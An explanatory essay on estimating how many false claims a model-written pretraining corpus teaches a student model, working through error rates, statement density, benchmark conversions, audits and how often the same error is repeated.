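# Estimating how many false claims a synthetic training corpus teaches a model

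## What synthetic corpora are and what is being estimated

A synthetic training corpus is text that one language model, the teacher, has written to train another, the student. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. It learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its predictions over trillions of tokens. Until a few years ago, nearly all of those tokens came from web pages, books and encyclopedias written by people, but a large part now comes from other models. Some of what a teacher writes is false, and pretraining trains the student to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. The problem is to estimate how many false claims the student learns as a result.

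Developers turned to synthetic text mainly because good human text was running short. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes a "data wall", meaning that once collections reached trillions of tokens, crawling more of the web added little useful text. Strict filtering made the shortage worse. It removed around 90% of the raw material for two popular collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), the paper on NVIDIA's rewritten web data. Repeating the remaining text helps less and less after about four passes.

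Rewriting a page lets a model train on the same information again without repeating the same words. Su and colleagues tested this on students with 8 billion parameters (weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). One student saw its best web pages eight times. For another, they replaced four of those repetitions with model-written versions, and the average score on ten benchmarks rose modestly, from 55.8 to 56.7. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large data budgets, their students reached a given level of prediction error five to ten times faster on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text than on web text alone.

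### Free generation and source-based rewriting

Teachers produce text in two quite different ways, and the difference matters a good deal for how errors get in.

In free generation, the teacher receives only a topic or a prompt and writes from memory. To make textbooks this way, Kang and colleagues drew keywords at random from web pages and asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for chapters on them, with definitions, worked examples and sometimes exercises. The prompts stressed accuracy, but the teacher had no sources to check against, so every name and date came from its weights.

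In source-based rewriting, the teacher restates an existing document, for example as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. The facts are supposed to come from the document, so a much weaker teacher can do the job. DatologyAI calls this approach "source rephrasing", as opposed to "generator-driven", and judged that it had become the dominant one by 2025.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) lists the mistakes in one model-written document, and they illustrate errors of memory. The document placed the glue maker UHU in the Netherlands, though the company is German, and credited the Nordic Swan Ecolabel to Sweden's environment agency, though the Nordic Council of Ministers set it up. The model was given a related document to start from, so this was not purely free generation, but it was composing a new text, and the wrong details presumably came from its weights. Both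 mistakes are close to the truth, so they are easy to miss.

Rewriting introduces a different kind of error, typically by losing a distinction that a correct source made. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) includes four rewrites of a single web page about Paul Revere Williams, a Los Angeles architect who died in 1980. Two of them name the comedian Ellen DeGeneres among his clients, although she was in her early twenties when he died. The likeliest explanation is that the page mentioned her as a later owner of a house he had designed, and the teacher merged owners and clients into one list when it condensed the page into a table and a tutorial. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't include the original page.

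A rewriter can also spread an error by accurately rewriting a page that was already wrong. Su and colleagues ran their best pages through five different prompts, so a wrong date on one of those pages could enter the corpus up to five more times.

Some data sits between the two methods. For one set described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a teacher model read a scientific passage, wrote a hard question inspired by it, and then answered the question without access to the passage. The developers wanted to draw out the teacher's reasoning, and they kept 4.3 million of these examples, about 31.7 billion tokens. The answers are free generation when counting errors, even though a catalogue might well list the set as grounded in real documents.

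### How large these corpora are, and who writes them

The first large open example was Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that the company Hugging Face released in 2024. By the company's count, it contains 25 billion tokens in 30 million samples. It is now mostly of historical interest. The rewritten corpora that followed are far larger, and the largest with published figures was used to train Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the company Arcee AI. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI generated the data with methods that build on BeyondWeb, its rewriting recipe. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, for which the French company PleIAs started from only 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The company cut the articles into segments and generated 100 questions, with answers, from each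 segment.

| Corpus | Method | Teacher | Synthetic tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia (2024) | free generation | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC (2024) | rewriting | Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.9 trillion | Su and colleagues |
| REWIRE (2025) | rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC-v2.1 (2025), main rewritten part | rewriting | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1 trillion | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
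| SYNTH (2025) | questions and answers from Wikipedia passages | small models fine-tuned for the task | 80 billion | *It's All Training* |
| Trinity Large, rewritten web text (2026) | rewriting | not named | 6.5 trillion | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| FinePhrase (2026) | rewriting | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | Niklaus and colleagues |

Most of these teachers are small open models, much less capable than the best available. One reason is that small models need less compute. FinePhrase took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, while REWIRE, a smaller corpus with a much bigger teacher, took about 352,000. The other reason is that bigger teachers have not clearly helped. DatologyAI saw little improvement from rewriters above 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues saw none worth the extra compute above 1 billion, except with one elaborate prompt.

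But "helped" in these studies means that the student scored better on benchmarks, and nobody chose the teachers for truthfulness. Niklaus and colleagues preferred SmolLM2 to a Qwen model of the same size because SmolLM2's output was more varied and its students did better, even though it got markedly fewer of its equations right. Su and colleagues say they did not verify the factual accuracy of their rewrites or their fidelity to the originals. They also saw slight drops on some tasks after rewriting low-quality pages, and suggest that misinformation from the rewriting may be responsible.

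The synthetic share of a student's training data varies a lot. About 30% of Nemotron-CC is rewritten text. For Trinity Large's 20-trillion-token mix, DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including code and non-English text, which would be about two fifths of the mix if all of them were used. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, reports filtered and rewritten web text as one combined share, about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. Rewritten web text alone is therefore a smaller share, though the mix also contains other synthetic data. The students in *It's All Training* were trained only on SYNTH.

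Experiments disagree on the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues settled on roughly 30% for rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues used an even split by default, but when they tested shares from 10% to 90%, they got their best scores at 60% and above. Different measures may fully explain the disagreement, since Kang's group measured prediction error on mostly human-written text and Niklaus's group used benchmark questions. A share between a third and a half is now common, so checking all the synthetic text in a run of 20 trillion tokens would mean checking roughly 7 to 10 trillion tokens.

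### False claims, false statements and learning

A false claim is a false proposition, such as "Ellen DeGeneres was a client of Paul Revere Williams". A false statement is one occurrence of a false claim in the corpus, however it is worded. The table and the tutorial about Williams contain the same false claim, so they contribute one false claim and, if we count once per document, two false statements.

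The number of false statements in a corpus is easy to confuse with the number of false claims it teaches. A million false statements could be a million unrelated errors that each occur once, or 2,000 claims that each occur 500 times. Checking a random sample of documents would give about the same error rate for both corpora, but a student model might learn very different beliefs from them.

A student model has learned a false claim if, when asked about the subject in wording that was not in its training data, it asserts the claim or gives it a higher probability than the true alternative. The new wording rules out recitation. A model may complete a sentence it has seen many times and still answer a plain question on the subject correctly, in which case it has memorized the words without learning the claim. Asserting a claim without being shown options is also a harder test than preferring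 it from a list, so experiments that use different tests can report different rates of learning from the same training text.

It is fairly clear that synthetic text can teach facts in roughly this sense. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA had a teacher model turn factual statements from Wikipedia into short question-and-answer pairs, and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall that the developers had converted to multiple choice, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%. Some of that gain may come from practice with the question format. Still, the developers made the data to teach a model facts, and nothing in the training process would have stopped it from learning a false claim in the same way.

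*Believe It or Not* (2025) applies stricter standards than this, testing how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them with synthetic documents. In one test, models trained on such documents rated the documents as more realistic than the original model did. A student could pass a test of new wording but fail a deeper one like this. The shallower standard seems right for estimating damage, because a false answer misleads the user regardless of how firmly the model would defend it.

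### The estimate as four questions

Getting from "this teacher makes mistakes" to "this student has learned so many false claims" takes answers to four questions.

The natural starting point for estimating how many false statements a corpus contains is the teacher's error rate, but evaluators measure errors per answer or per document, while corpus size is measured in tokens. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), for instance, a model judge found a factual error in 15.09% of the synthetic documents it read, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors each of those documents had. The error rate also has to match the method used to generate the corpus. A teacher's score on a closed-book quiz is useful for estimating errors in free generation, but rather little use for estimating how faithfully the same model would rewrite a page it can see.

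The effect of a false claim on the student depends on its exposure count, the number of times the claim appears in the student's training, including paraphrases and repeated passes over the data. The count rises when the teacher gets several prompts for each page, or when several pages on one subject lead it to make the same mistake. Repeated passes can raise the count just as much. One of the comparison models in *It's All Training* was trained on English Wikipedia for about 17 passes, so a claim that occurred once in that text had an exposure count of about 17.

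The chance that a student model adopts a claim depends on how many times the model has been trained on it. It is often convenient to speak of a learning threshold, the number of exposures at which that chance becomes substantial. The threshold is not sharp, and it depends on the student and on how the student is tested.

Student models are also trained on true sentences that contradict the false claim. For a famous person's birthplace there may be thousands. For an obscure subject there may be almost none. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* mentions 5.4 million model-written summaries of court cases, and for many of those cases the decision could well be the only other account in the training data. The synthetic share of the mix also matters, because teacher-written text takes up room that human text could have filled. When a student trains wholly on synthetic text, any correction has to come from the same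 pipeline that produced the error.

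## From an error rate to a number of false statements

The number of false statements in a corpus is the number of statements it contains multiplied by the share of them that are false. Developers report the size of a corpus in tokens, so the calculation also needs a conversion from tokens to statements:

F = T × d × e

Here F is the number of false statements, T is the number of tokens, d is the number of checkable statements per token, and e is the share of those statements that are false.

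Cosmopedia has 25 billion tokens. If it makes one checkable statement per 25 tokens, or roughly one per sentence, it contains 1 billion statements. At a 5% error rate, 50 million of them are false. FinePhrase has 486 billion tokens, or about 19.4 billion statements at the same density. Its teacher was given the page it was rewriting, so suppose that only 1% of the statements are false. That is about 194 million false statements, nearly four times as many as in Cosmopedia.

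Only the token counts in these examples are real data. The density of one in 25 and the error rates of 5% and 1% are assumptions, and F is proportional to each of them. If the true error rate is a third of the assumed one, the true number of false statements is a third of the estimate.

### Counting checkable statements

A statement is checkable if someone with good reference works could show it to be true or false. A lot of text, including opinions, advice, fiction and diary entries, contains few such statements or none. In the audit in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, the model judge sorted 10,000 documents from each source into three groups: those with a factual error, those without one, and those whose factuality was undefined. About a third of the synthetic documents fell into the undefined group. *Continually self-improving AI* gives almost the same share, 31%, for real documents.

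If a third of Cosmopedia is like this, and only the rest has one checkable statement per 25 tokens, the corpus contains 667 million checkable statements instead of 1 billion. At a 5% error rate, 33 million of them are false.

The format of the text also affects d. For FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues had web pages rewritten as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical word problems. A table can contain a fact every few tokens. A word problem about someone buying twelve apples contains no claims about the real world, although its arithmetic can be wrong. In the table prompt, the researchers also asked for a question and answer based on the table, so some facts appear twice in the same document. Counting a claim once per document keeps these repeats from inflating d.

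Both d and e depend on how finely we divide sentences into statements. "UHU is a Dutch company that makes glue" could be one false statement, or one false statement and one true one. Either way it contributes one false statement. But multiplying a d based on whole sentences by an e based on separate claims would give half a false statement, and over a whole corpus the estimate of F would be badly off. The safest way to get both numbers is to divide a sample of documents into claims, count the claims per token, and check each claim.

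### Which published error rates fit

For free generation, the best match to e is a claim-by-claim score on long text. The best-known method of this kind, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), breaks a text into short "atomic" claims and reports the share that a reference source supports. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside LongFact, a later test of long answers. Subtracting such a score from 100% approximates e, but the result is usually a little too high because true claims missing from the reference source also count as unsupported. The overestimate is largest for obscure subjects, which reference works cover least.

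This kind of score also depends on what the teacher was writing. A model may get far more details wrong in biographies of minor politicians than in an introduction to photosynthesis, so a score on biographies is a poor guide to the error rate in a corpus of science textbooks.

Source-based rewriting needs a different measure, faithfulness, which compares the rewritten text with the document the teacher saw. Faithfulness is not the same as truth, since the teacher may add a correct fact from memory or accurately repeat an error in the source. If s is the share of the source's statements that are false, and r is the share of rewritten statements that the teacher got wrong by misreading or adding something, then for small values e is about s + r. A perfect faithfulness score means r is zero, but e is then still about s.

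The 1% for FinePhrase is still a guess, because the student benchmark scores that guided its design don't measure r. A teacher's score on someone else's summarization test isn't a good replacement either, because restating a cleanly structured news article is much easier than turning a messy web page into a table.

The easiest error rates to find for current models come from short-answer tests. Each question asks for one fact, so each answer makes roughly one claim, which a grader can compare with a known correct answer. These rates are a guide to how often a model errs when it generates text freely, but not when it rewrites existing text.

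### Converting the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a short-answer test with regularly updated results. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models answer without search tools.

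A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

The test's best-known result is the "hallucination rate", and it is tempting to use it as e. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

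hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator of this fraction excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 1% of its answers were wrong.

Converting it takes the model's accuracy, the share of all questions that it answered correctly:

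share of questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If, for illustration, Astra's accuracy were 50%, it would answer (1 − 0.5) × 0.59, or 29.5%, of all questions wrongly. Its true accuracy is probably higher, and its share of wrong answers lower, because it had the second-highest accuracy of any model in November 2026.

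When a model declines to answer, it makes no statement that could be false, so the comparable figure for a corpus is the share of wrong answers among the answers given. In the example, the model answered 79.5% of the questions and got 29.5% of all the questions wrong, so about 37% of its answers were wrong (29.5 / 79.5).

The results for four recent models show how much these measures can differ. The figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate were calculated from their other scores. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

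| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the most factual knowledge of these four models and also makes the most false statements. Gemini 4 Argon has the least knowledge, but it rarely answers when its confidence is low.

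A model can also have a low hallucination rate but a high error rate among the answers it gives. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, but its accuracy was 16%, against 39% for GPT-5. About 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, as were about 56% of GPT-5's. If both models had been teachers writing about these topics, Haiku might have written fewer statements than GPT-5, with nearly the same share of them false.

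Even after conversion, these percentages are probably too high for ordinary synthetic text. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. For the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. A teacher model writing a chapter on photosynthesis mostly makes claims that also appear on thousands of web pages. It also chooses which facts to include, so it can leave out a date it doesn't know.

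But there are also reasons to expect more errors. The models in the table have learned many more facts than the small ones that usually serve as teachers. The test's instructions are to answer only if confident, while prompts for textbook chapters usually don't include such an instruction. If Gemini 4 Carbon had to answer every question, and got wrong every one it now declines or answers only partially, its error rate would rise from 5% to 42%.

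This willingness to guess can change a lot without any loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy did not fall. So a developer who wants to use a short-answer score as e should test the actual teacher, with questions on the corpus's topics and instructions close to the ones that produced the corpus.

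### Why the error rate varies by topic

A teacher is much more likely to be wrong about facts that were rare in its own training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this, using birthdays as the main example. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out from other facts about that person.

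Their argument starts by comparing writing with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can sort them: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly. Simplified slightly, the result is:

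writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text.

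When a model has never seen a person's birthday, it can only guess whether a given date is right, so its sorting error rate is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is 1/364. The formula then gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 1/364 − δ. If δ is small, the model will almost always be wrong when it states such a birthday.

We can estimate how often this happens with an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. If many of the facts in a large sample of text appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample doesn't include. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, roughly 20% of the birthdays in similar new text will be new to the model. A model that imitates its training text will state birthdays for these people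 about as often as the text does, and will get nearly all of them wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

The 20% is hypothetical, and the bound applies to a base model, which has only been pretrained. Nearly all teachers have had further training, which can teach them to leave out what they don't know, but this doesn't always work. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

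The argument also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, which can only raise the error rate. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched large collections of training text for nonexistent software packages that models had named. In one case, about 72% of the names were there. In errors about pairs of people, the two names rarely appeared in the same training document, so the models had probably made up the connection themselves.

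Errors also have causes other than rarity. Hu and colleagues gave models short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, and models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues think the models favor the more familiar name or association over the decisive detail. These rates shouldn't go into the formula, because the questions are deliberately misleading, but they suggest that a teacher can confuse two people even when it has learned enough about both to tell them apart.

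All this means that a single value of e is an average over topics with very different error rates. If w₁ is the share of statements on the first topic and e₁ the error rate there, and so on for the others, then:

F = T × d × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

Suppose 90% of the statements in a corpus are about well-known subjects, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are about obscure ones, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 2.9%, so a corpus of 1 billion statements would contain 29 million false ones, 9 million about well-known subjects and 20 million about obscure ones. An auditor who checked only the well-known subjects would estimate 10 million for the whole corpus, about a third of the true number.

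The shares have to come from the corpus, and the error rates from the teacher. Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in the six domains of AA-Omniscience came from three different labs, so the safer teacher for law may not be the safer one for medicine.

### What audits of synthetic text have found

The most direct way to estimate e is to check a sample of the corpus. There may be no published claim-by-claim audit of Cosmopedia, Nemotron-CC or FinePhrase, although all three are free to download. Existing audits cover other synthetic text and count documents or answers with at least one error.

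The largest of them is the one in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, whose method trains a model to write new documents related to existing ones. Here are its results, with the comparison to real text from *Continually self-improving AI*:

| Documents | With a factual error | With a factual error, of those that were checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, smaller run (200 billion tokens) | 15.09% | 23% |
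| Synthetic, larger run (1 trillion tokens) | 8.65% | 13% |
| Real | 1.81% | 2.6% |

The run with more data produced fewer errors. The rarity argument predicts this, because more facts appear more than once in a larger training set, but two runs are only a weak test of it.

Converting these percentages into e requires assuming how many statements a document contains. Cosmopedia's documents average about 830 tokens, or 33 statements at one per 25 tokens. If the audited documents were about that long and errors occurred independently, the share of documents with at least one error would be 1 − (1 − e)³³. An error rate of 5% would put an error in 82% of documents. The judge found errors in far fewer, and a share of 23% implies an e of only about 0.8%.

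Errors probably aren't independent, though. A teacher that is weak on a subject may make several errors in one document. If each faulty document contained five errors, e would be about 3.5%. In a corpus the size of Cosmopedia, an error rate between 0.8% and 3.5% means 8 to 35 million false statements, compared with 50 million under the original 5% assumption. Cosmopedia had a different teacher and different prompts, so these figures only check whether 5% is plausible. They suggest it is somewhat high.

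The same calculation for real documents gives an error rate of about 0.08%. If the pages behind FinePhrase were equally accurate, errors copied from them would add about 16 million false statements to the 194 million from an assumed 1% rewriting error rate. I expect ordinary web pages to be less accurate, but rewriting would still add more false statements than copying unless the teacher's rewriting error rate was far below 1%.

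*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a higher rate from a much smaller audit of 40 synthetic answers, drawn from a set used to train an advice model. Eleven of them, or 27.5%, contained at least one clearly false or invented claim. Including less certain cases, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the figure to 40%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 16% to 43%. To estimate an e of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, an auditor would have to check about 9,500 randomly chosen claims.

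### Correcting for an imperfect fact-checker

Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so auditors usually use another language model. That model misses some false statements and flags some true ones. When false statements are rare, even a few false alarms can badly distort the estimate.

Let q be the share of statements that the checker flags, h the share of false statements that it catches, and a the share of true statements that it wrongly flags. The flagged statements are the false ones it catches plus the true ones it gets wrong:

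q = h × e + a × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (q − a) / (h − a)

Suppose a checker flags 5% of the statements in a sample, catches 80% of false statements, and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. Then e is (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. Out of 1,000 statements, 26 are false. The checker flags 21 of those and 29 of the 974 true ones, so more than half of its 50 flags are false alarms. For a corpus of 1 billion statements, the correction reduces the estimate from 50 million false statements to 26 million.

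The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the checker wrongly flags 4% of true statements instead of 3%, e falls by half, to 1.3%. An auditor therefore needs a good estimate of a, which comes from running the checker on a large number of statements that people have confirmed to be true. Running it on a separate set of known false statements gives h. Both sets should resemble the corpus, because a checker that does well on statements about famous people may do badly on statements about court cases.

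*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* reports no such human check of the judge's verdicts and acknowledges that its rate could therefore be too high or too low. For the larger audit, the real documents provide a partial check. The judge flagged only 1.81% of them, so its false-alarm rate on real documents was hardly more than that, even if every flag was wrong. Unless the judge raises false alarms more often on synthetic text than on real text, most of the 15.09% of synthetic documents that it flagged in the smaller run did contain errors.

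Missed errors could matter much more. If the judge caught only half of the faulty documents, the correction would raise the estimated share of documents with an error from 15% to between 28% and 30%, depending on the false-alarm rate. To find out how many it missed, people would have to check a sample of the documents it passed.

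## How often the same false claim is repeated

The number of false statements in a corpus doesn't show how often any one false claim occurs. To estimate that, take a question that the corpus answers in several places, such as which country the glue maker UHU comes from, and one false answer, such as the Netherlands. The expected number of times a student meets that answer in training is:

E = n × s × k

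Here n is the number of passages in the corpus that answer the question, s is the share of them that give this false answer, and k is the number of times the student trains on the corpus. If 400 passages mention UHU's home country, 30% of them name the Netherlands, and the student trains on the corpus twice, E is 400 × 0.3 × 2, or 240.

A passage counts toward n if it answers the question, rightly or wrongly, even if the question isn't its main subject. A chapter on adhesives that mentions UHU in passing counts as much as an article about the company. Someone with a perfect search tool could count n × s directly in a finished corpus. Otherwise s has to be estimated by testing the teacher, which makes E a prediction.

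The teacher's error rate on a question is the sum of the shares s of all the false answers. Suppose a teacher gets a little-known chemist's birthday and birthplace wrong in all 400 passages about him. If it picks the birthday at random each time, any one wrong date appears about once. If it names the same wrong birthplace every time, that birthplace appears 400 times. Both errors add 400 false statements to the corpus, but their exposure counts are very different.

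Here are some more examples, all with invented numbers:

| False claim | n | s | k | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular wrong birthday, when the teacher picks at random | 400 | 1/364 | 1 | about 1 |
| A wrong birthplace in half of the passages | 400 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 |
| The same wrong birthplace in every passage | 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| An error in one source page, kept in ten rewrites | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
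| The same error, with four passes over the rewrites | 10 | 1 | 4 | 40 |

### What raises the number of passages and passes

In free generation, n depends mostly on how developers choose their prompts. Many start from a list of topics and ask for several documents on each. If they request each topic for four audiences in five formats, the teacher writes 20 documents per topic, and a basic fact about the topic could appear in all 20. Topics also overlap. "Adhesives", "German manufacturers" and "office supplies" could each lead to a passage about UHU, so n can be much larger than the number of documents per topic.

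Some developers vary the output by adding a seed, which is a keyword or a short extract from an existing text, to each prompt. The seeds then determine which subjects come up often. In the textbooks by Kang and colleagues, for example, the keywords are drawn at random from web pages, so a word that is common on the web starts more chapters than a rare one. A seed can also change s, because an extract that contains the right answer makes the teacher less likely to get it wrong, while an extract with a false answer may lead the teacher to copy it.

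In source-based rewriting, n grows with the number of source pages that answer the question and the number of times each page is rewritten. If the teacher rewrites a page with a wrong date ten times, the error can appear up to ten times in the training data, or eleven if the original page is also included. The actual count will be lower when rewrites drop or correct the date, as some will. Errors that websites copy from one another can appear even more often. If 20 pages have the same wrong date and each is rewritten five times, the rewrites give up to 100 exposures.

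Question-and-answer formats can repeat a false claim even more often. SYNTH uses 100 questions per segment of a Wikipedia article, so a false sentence could turn up in dozens of answers, although answers about other sentences wouldn't repeat it.

A teacher's own misreading of a page may not recur in every rewrite. In the example from Niklaus and colleagues, two of the four rewrites named Ellen DeGeneres as a client of Paul Revere Williams. If all four said who his clients were, then n is 4, s is one half, and one pass over the rewrites gives an exposure count of 2. An error already on the page would probably have a higher s, because each rewrite starts from the same false sentence.

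The number of passes, k, is usually the easiest factor to find, since developers choose it. It can be below 1 when the student trains on only a sample of the corpus. It can also differ between parts of the training mix, because developers often repeat the text they consider best. The exposure count, E, is then the sum of n × s × k over the parts. If a false claim occurs 50 times in textbooks that the student sees once and 20 times in rewritten articles that it sees four times, E is 50 + 80, or 130.

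Replacing repetitions with rewrites doesn't reduce a false claim's exposure count if every rewrite keeps the claim. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, one student saw the best web pages eight times, and another got rewrites in place of four of those repetitions. A false sentence on one of those pages would then have had an exposure count of 8 for both students, though the second would have seen the claim in more varied wording.

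### How consistently teachers repeat a wrong answer

The share s is much harder to estimate than n or k. A common way to study it is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did this for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. They recorded each model's greedy answer, which it produces by choosing the most probable token at every step. When that answer was wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more answers. If all 15 meant the same thing as the greedy answer, they called the error self-consistent.

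Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Switching to a larger teacher may therefore greatly lower the error rate without removing many of the most repeated false claims. The models date from 2024, but their age matters less here than in a study of the best current systems, because many synthetic corpora come from teachers of similar size and age.

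For a self-consistent error, s is probably close to 1, at least when the prompt stays the same. Fifteen matching answers don't prove that it is exactly 1, because a model that gave the same wrong answer 82% of the time would produce 15 matches about 5% of the time. The test can also miss errors that matter a lot. A model that gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time passes only about one time in five, so Tan and colleagues would usually have classed its error as inconsistent, even though the error would have an exposure count of 360 in 400 passages.

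Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which made answers look more stable than they would be in many corpora. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. At 0.5, it squares those probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favors the most likely token. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 70% and its only rival has 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 84%. Text generated at a temperature of 1 will therefore probably have a lower s than this test suggests.

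Invented software packages provide a test closer to corpus generation, because the model writes freely. Models sometimes recommend packages (collections of ready-made code) that don't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million packages that the models named, 440,445 did not exist. These had 205,474 different names, so each invented name occurred about twice on average.

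The average hides a sharp split. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package and ran each one ten more times. The middle rows of this table follow from the totals they published:

| How often the invented name returned in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Every time | 43% |
| Two to nine times | 15% |
| Once | 3% |
| Never | 39% |

If the names in the second row returned about half the time, the average s is roughly 0.5, but most of the names were either almost certain to return or unlikely to. Giving every false claim an s of 0.5 would therefore be too low for the claims that the teacher repeats constantly and too high for the many that it hardly repeats.

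The experiment is also more likely to include stable names, because a name had to occur once before the researchers could test it. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to a false statement picked at random from a corpus, but they overestimate how stable a typical false claim is.

### What happens when the prompt changes

A corpus rarely contains hundreds of answers to the same prompt. The teacher might mention the same fact in a biography, a quiz and a chapter for children, and its answer could depend on which one it is writing. A useful s is therefore an average over the prompts that produced the corpus.

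In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied how changing the prompt can change a model's answers to individual questions while its overall accuracy stays about the same, which they call prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a medical test, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. For TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, they put the six example questions that came before the real one in 50 different orders.

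On Med-HALT, five of the six models in the main comparison changed their answer at least once on 50% to 61% of the questions. The sixth, Llama3-8B-Instruct, did so on 31%. On TruthfulQA, the six models' rates ranged from 17% to 23%.

The 50% figure doesn't show that most medical errors have a low s. It includes questions that a model usually answered correctly, and a question counts even if the answer changed only once in 20 orderings. A model that chose the same wrong option 19 times out of 20 would have an s of 0.95 and still add to the figure.

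A stricter classification by Ganesh and colleagues is more useful. It counts an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt have at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer. With 20 versions, at least 18 must produce the same answer. Most errors on TruthfulQA met this standard, so their s would be about 0.9 or higher. Errors on Med-HALT were more often unstable, especially when the answer was a number.

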